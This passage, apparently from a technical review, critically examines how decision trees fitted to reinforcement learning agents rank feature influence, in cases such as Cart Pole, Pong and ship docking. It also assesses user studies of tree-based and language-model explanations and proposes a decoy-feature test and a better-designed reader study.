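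The table compares this reduced network with decision trees six levels deep that could use every input. The errors are average differences from the full network's settings over the final year.

| | Network with nine inputs | Trees with all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same control strategy as the full network | 97% | 90% |
| Temperature error | 0.75 °C | 0.78 °C |
| Humidity error | 3.43 points | 3.88 points |
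| Fresh-air error | 4 points | 12 points |

Stieger says the reduced network's errors are consistently lower than the trees'. That is true of the averages in the table, but the reduced network's error is higher for six of the nine individual settings. In zone 2, for example, its temperature is off by 1.23 °C, compared with 0.45 °C for the tree.

The 97% is good evidence that the network's choice of strategy depends little on how the other 28 inputs vary, at least when the nine are present. The evidence would be stronger with a control that kept nine random inputs, since that might also give a high figure if one strategy is right nearly all year. The reduced network also never controlled the building, so the test couldn't show whether small errors would accumulate.

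Averages can also create impossible states. The controller's inputs represent the time and date with sines and cosines, which average about zero over whole years. No hour or date has a sine and cosine that are both zero, so a network given both averages receives a time or date that doesn't exist.

The same thesis also compares trees with a network in another case, though there Stieger stresses the agreement. Both rankings put carbon dioxide levels near the top, which makes sense because these levels indicate whether people are in the room. The network's ranking is based on integrated gradients, which add up the network's sensitivity to each input on the way from a reference state to the actual one. It puts carbon dioxide in zone 2 first, whereas the trees' ranking puts carbon dioxide in zone 4 first and doesn't have the zone 2 level in its top ten. The two top tens share only four inputs.

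Carbon dioxide levels in different zones probably rise and fall together during working hours, so this could be another case of a tree using one feature where the network uses a similar one. Some of the difference could also reflect a change in the network, because the gradient scores cover the controller's whole learning period, while the trees learned from its last few years, when it had largely stopped changing.

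### Retraining without a feature

Stieger also trained new agents from scratch with features removed. For Cart Pole, a tree fitted to the agents' actions ranked the pole's angular velocity first and the cart's position last. A score computed on the network, the input value multiplied by the gradient, ranked position first and pole angle last. New agents trained without position did about as well as those with all four features. Without pole angle, the PPO agents almost always succeeded, but the DQN agents failed to learn the task.

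In Lunar Lander, the network-based ranking did better. Its two lowest-ranked features were the sensors that detect whether each leg touches the ground, and agents trained without them did well. The tree's two lowest-ranked features were one of those sensors and the horizontal position. Without these two, the DQN and PPO agents together solved only about a fifth of the episodes. Across both tasks, removing the features that the tree ranked lowest gave an average success rate of 45%, compared with 58% for the network-based ranking and 68% for a ranking that added the two scores.

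These results are useful for choosing sensors, but they don't show which ranking describes the original network. Even if an agent trained without position learns to do the task, the original agent may still use position, for instance to stay near the centre of the track. Stieger takes the failure of the network-based ranking in Cart Pole as a sign that it may be flawed, but the ranking could be right about the network even if the task doesn't require position.

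Another reason to doubt that ranking is that, like the docking attributions, it gives low scores to features that stay near zero, and a good controller keeps the pole's angle near zero. To find out what the trained network uses, one would have to shuffle the position values in the network's inputs.

This tree, which imitates actions, ranks the pole's velocity first in Cart Pole, while the LMUTs that Liu and colleagues fitted to Q values rank it last. We would expect this difference if pole velocity matters mostly for the choice between actions and little for the value of the state. The networks were different, though, so the comparison doesn't settle whether this is the reason.

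### Hiding the opponent in Pong

One way to test what a trained agent relies on is to change the game without changing the agent. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained agents on named objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two paddles, instead of pixels (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). A small network learns to pick actions from these features, and VIPER then turns it into a decision tree.

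In the Pong state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. They concluded that the agent largely ignores the ball. They also found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. Since the ball also flickers on the screen, the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

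With a correlation that high, a tree could split on the opponent's paddle even if its teacher network relied on the ball, so the split alone proves little about the teacher. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The trees dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks that had learned from pixels. The trees' failure follows from their splits, but the pixel networks' failure is more informative because the trees were not fitted to those networks.

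Methods that highlight the important parts of the screen had not made this clear. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a strong Pong agent that attends to little besides its own paddle, and not to the ball, as the ball approaches. The paper's explanation is that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent barely needs to watch them, and that the agent has overfitted to this opponent. In the 2024 experiments, similar methods highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks seemed to play for sensible reasons.

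Hiding the opponent has the same weakness as shuffling. The networks had never seen a screen with only one paddle, so they might have failed because the picture was strange rather than because they were following the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues also made a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This is a better test in principle, because each object looks normal and only the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle is broken. The researchers cite both versions as reasons to doubt the highlighted maps, but the fall to random play they describe occurred with the invisible opponent.

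They also trained new agents without the opponent in the features. These agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent, so the task doesn't require seeing the opponent, even though the earlier agents depended on it.

In this case a tree led people to a real and unexpected dependence, whereas the power-grid tree would have misled them about the teacher. But they got the clue from reading a decision path, not from an influence score, and they needed an experiment on the networks to confirm the dependence.

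### Planting a known reliance

In all of these studies, researchers had to infer what the network relies on. A more decisive test would use a network where they already know what it relies on.

Mountain Car would be enough for this. An experimenter could give the network a third input, a decoy, and fill it with random numbers during training so that it carries no useful information. After training, they would set the weights on the decoy to zero, which guarantees that it has no effect, and check that the network still drives well. They would then set the decoy equal to the velocity while collecting data for the tree. The network would drive exactly as before, so the decoy's correct influence is zero and any influence the tree gives it is an error.

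Swapping the first network's weights on velocity and the decoy gives a second network that depends on the decoy and ignores velocity. When the two inputs are equal, both networks give the same outputs, so they produce the same training data and the same tree. Any score computed from that tree must be wrong for at least one of them.

The more useful experiment is therefore to weaken the match between the decoy and the velocity gradually. Suppose the network's output is the velocity's sign, 1 or −1 equally often, and the decoy has the same sign in 95% of states. Splitting on the velocity removes all the variance in the output, while splitting on the decoy removes 81%, so the tree splits on the velocity, as it should. A decoy that summarises several features, like the sum *c* in the earlier example, is harder to rule out.

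Researchers could repeat this with different correlations, tree sizes and kinds of decoy to measure how much influence the tree assigns to features the network doesn't use. Anyone with a real mimic tree could then check whether its features are correlated strongly enough to cause this error.

None of the policy studies discussed here built a known reliance into a network in this way and compared it with a tree's influence scores. Delfosse and colleagues discovered the dependence on the opponent after training, and RAMi's intervention changed a learned variable whose role in the network nobody knew beforehand.

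The power grid would be a good place to try this. Researchers could train a teacher that receives no topology variables, then fit a tree that receives them. If the bus assignment of element 8 still ranked first, the result would show that a tree can produce this ranking even when its teacher has no access to the feature.

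## Studies of people who read the explanations

An influence score that describes the network correctly is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. A study of readers can measure whether they understand the tree, whether they trust the agent, and whether their beliefs about the agent are correct. Suppose a Mountain Car network uses the velocity feature, while its mimic tree splits on a copy of that feature. A reader could follow every branch of the tree correctly, come to trust the agent, and still wrongly expect it to drive well after the original velocity sensor fails.

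For a long time, researchers mostly assumed that people find trees easy to understand. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticized one method for building tree policies for claiming this without human experiments, which left it unclear how far the claim was true. Several groups have since run such experiments, mostly small ones.

### Recognising the features

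Liu and colleagues tested RAMi, their method for fitting small trees to learned object features, by interviewing 12 reinforcement learning practitioners from four universities. They introduced three kinds of explanation, using Flappy Bird as the example, and asked the participants to describe what each one captured and then rank the three. The first, a saliency map, marks the regions of the screen where a disturbance most changes the network's output. The second, super-pixels, marks the pixels that an ordinary tree splits on. The third, RAMi's own tree, splits on latent features such as the distance between the bird and a pillar.

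| Explanation | Participants who recognised what it captured |
|---|---|
| Latent features | 12 of 12 |
| Saliency map | 7 of 12 |
| Super-pixels | 4 of 12 |

Ten of the twelve participants preferred the tree with latent features because its paths mean the same thing throughout the game and it is much smaller than the super-pixel tree. The other two preferred the saliency map because they found it more straightforward.

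With so few people, the gap between 12 and 7 could be due to chance. Five participants recognised the latent features but not the saliency map, and nobody did the reverse, so a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The gap between 12 and 4 is clearer (p = 0.008). The method's developers ran the survey themselves, although they interviewed each participant separately and didn't say which method was their own.

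The comparison was also uneven. Participants saw how the redrawn image changed with each latent feature, which shows the feature's meaning almost directly, whereas a super-pixel only shows a place on the screen. And the two trees differed so much in size that the preference may have had as much to do with size as with the features.

The survey measured whether people understood the tree's features and which explanation they liked. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict what the network would do, so the survey didn't test whether participants understood the network correctly.

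### Following a printed tree

In their study of ReShap, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a PPO network in Ms. Pac-Man. For each of four game states, participants had to predict the tree's action, not the network's. The researchers timed them and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output. At the end, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high").

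Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust. They present the answers, times and ratings only as charts, without stating any averages. The study had no control group and tested only one kind of explanation, so even highly accurate answers wouldn't show that this tree was easier to follow than an alternative. In the design they describe, participants watch clips of both the network and the tree and rate their trust in each, but when they recount the experiment they mention only the rating of the tree.

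The 16 features of each screen have no names or clear meaning, which Qian and colleagues list as a limitation. In their worked example, the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then feature 7 at most 1.97, then feature 11 at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. A reader can follow these steps by comparing numbers, without knowing anything about Ms. Pac-Man, so a correct answer shows only that the reader can follow the notation.

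It is also unclear which tree the participants saw. The four published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the published tree tests feature 13 first. A reader could not get past that test, so the questions may belong to another version of the tree. The published tree is also cut to three levels for readability, but it was the full tree that matched the network's return in Ms. Pac-Man. If participants saw a shortened tree, they learned to read a simpler model than the one that played well.

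Qian and colleagues also had a language model turn the worked example into prose. The resulting explanation is that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 fell below theirs. This is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why Ms. Pac-Man moved in terms a reader could understand.

### Language-model explanations

Prose explanations can help more when the features have names. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses a simulated search and rescue mission in 20 rooms, where a medic rescues victims and an engineer clears rubble that may be hiding them. The researchers fit a tree to an agent's actions and give a language model the conditions on the path that the current state follows through the tree. The model then writes a short explanation.

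The raw path can be hard to read. One example in the paper has 32 conditions, most of them about where the agents, rubble or victims are not. The accompanying explanation is two sentences long and essentially means that the engineer is moving east because there is rubble further along.

In the participant study, 29 people, mostly university students, watched an animation of an agent without being told what strategy it followed. They predicted its next move, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed wrong, and predicted again. The explanation came from one of four sources:

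- the language model, using the tree path
- the language model, using examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the path
- a template that listed the conditions on the tree path
- a human expert

People predicted the next move significantly better with the language model's account of the tree path than with the behaviour examples, the template or no explanation. The paper reports the size of each effect as an odds ratio. If someone would otherwise have a 50% chance of being right, an odds ratio of 4 raises it to 80%, and an odds ratio of 18 raises it to 95%. But the main text and the appendix assign the same three ratios to different comparisons:

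| Tree-path explanation compared with | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 |
| template listing the path | 18.14 | 4.01 |
| explanation from behaviour examples | 14.15 | 18.14 |

The difference matters for anyone who wants to show people a tree directly. If the main text is right, participants probably did worse with the raw path than with no explanation. If the appendix is right, the raw path helped them, but less than the prose did. The appendix seems more likely to be right. Participants made a prediction without an explanation every time, so the comparison with no explanation has the most data and should have the smallest standard error, and the ratio of 14.15 has the smallest standard error.

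The researchers found no significant difference between the language model's explanations of the tree path and the human expert's (p = 0.455). But only 16 pairs of answers differed, which is too few to show that the explanations are equally good. The p-value corresponds to a 10 to 6 split, which would also be unsurprising if one kind of explanation were considerably better.

Participants predicted much better with the tree-path explanations than with those from behaviour examples, but they rated the two about the same. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation from behaviour examples didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they still liked it as much as the tree-path one, or more, because they thought it could be true of some other agent.

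Participants also seemed poor at spotting false statements. They were not significantly more likely to mark an explanation as containing one when it did (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.609). The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect false statements, but the evidence is weak. The standard error they report implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.26 to 10, so the result is compatible with people being fairly good at it. It would still be unwise to rely on readers to catch the errors.

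Predicting the agent's next move tests a participant's understanding of the agent more directly than predicting the tree's output. But the system explains only states where the tree and the agent choose the same action. The trees matched the agents in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and its strategy, and participants were never tested on cases where the two differed.

A correct prediction can also rest on a wrong explanation. In a separate test, the researchers had the language model predict the moves of an agent that walked a fixed route and ignored victims and rubble. Using examples of the agent's behaviour, the model detected that it kept moving north and south and predicted 65% of its moves correctly, but never identified the reason for them. A person could do the same, so a study that only counts correct predictions can't establish that readers of the explanations know what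 the agent relies on.

### Preference and performance

Other studies have found that people prefer explanations that help them less. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared a decision tree, two kinds of text, and a program as explanations of an agent. People who saw the tree correctly predicted about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the agent's actions than people who read text, but they preferred to use the text.

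The advantage depended on the reader's computer science experience. Participants with little experience got about 2.2 more predictions right with one of the texts than with the tree. An average over all participants would not show this difference, nor would a study that recruited only practitioners, as RAMi's survey did. The policy here was itself a decision tree, so understanding the tree was enough to predict the agent correctly. That would not be enough with a mimic tree, which only approximates the policy.

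*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) showed people feature importance as maps. Its 30 participants ranked plain-language explanations highest, the maps second and decision trees last. They took longest with the trees but made significantly fewer consecutive mistakes with them than with language or maps, which suggests that the trees helped them recover after an error. Participants who preferred the maps did not perform best with maps.

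These maps are the closest any of the studies came to testing feature scores. No study gave readers a ranked list of influence scores for an agent, such as the one for Mountain Car, and checked what they concluded from it. A list is quicker to read than a tree but leaves out much of what the tree shows, so results for trees may not apply to lists.

### Displays for developers and ship operators

In their docking research, Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for developers and for the seafarers or operators who oversee the vessel. The researchers expect developers to be good at analysis but not necessarily to know much about ships. Developers work in a simulator, where a collision harms no one, and can study each episode for as long as they like. Operators know ships but may not have analytical training. They also have other instruments to watch and must decide quickly whether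 to take over before someone gets hurt.

The developer gets plots of all the attributions, states and actions at every step. The operator gets a picture of the vessel in the harbour, with the thruster forces drawn on it and the attributions merged into four groups. Gjærum and colleagues warn that a high score for velocity means that velocity was important to the prediction, not that the vessel is moving fast. An operator in a hurry could easily confuse the two, since the display shows both the vessel's state and the scores.

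The developer's plots also shade the gap between the network's actions and the tree's. The paper describes nothing similar in the operator's display, though the operator may need it more, because when the tree disagrees with the network, the scores explain an action that the vessel isn't taking.

Gjærum and colleagues didn't test either display on users. They say the intended users should evaluate how efficiently the displays convey information and how they affect trust. A more useful test for operators would measure whether a display helps them decide better when to take over. More trust is an improvement only if the network is reliable, because an operator who trusts a faulty one will step in too late.

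### Testing whether readers are right

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a user study whose design would also work for a mimic tree. The researchers recruited 70 people online and randomly assigned 37 to receive explanations and 33 to a control group without them. The agent had to gather ingredients and use various devices to complete a recipe. The explanations came from a world model, which is a learned model of how the environment changes. The main hypothesis was that people with explanations would identify the causes of the agent's failures more accurately. Separate hypotheses covered satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

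For influence scores, the questions should be about how the network responds when one feature changes. In a Mountain Car study, the experimenter could ask participants, "If the velocity sensor gave the opposite reading, would the car still accelerate in the same direction?" The experimenter would then make that change, run the network and mark the answers against its output. Marking them against the tree would repeat the problem with the ReShap study.

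The two networks with swapped weights from the previous section would be a hard test, because one uses velocity and the other uses the decoy, yet both produce the same tree. If half the readers are asked about each network, the correct answers for the two groups are opposite. Readers who rely only on the tree will give the same answers in both groups, so they will be right half the time on average, however well they understand it. The experimenter could then check whether the tree made readers more confident without making them more accurate.

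The study should also include networks that the tree describes correctly, since a reader who distrusts every explanation would do well on the misleading ones. One control group could watch the agent play without an explanation. Another could see the scores with the feature names shuffled, to check whether people respond to the ranking's content or just to having a ranking.

Such a study would have to be larger than most of those above. If each person answers one question and the explanation raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 80%, the experimenter needs about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the share rises only to 65%, the experimenter needs about 170 per group.
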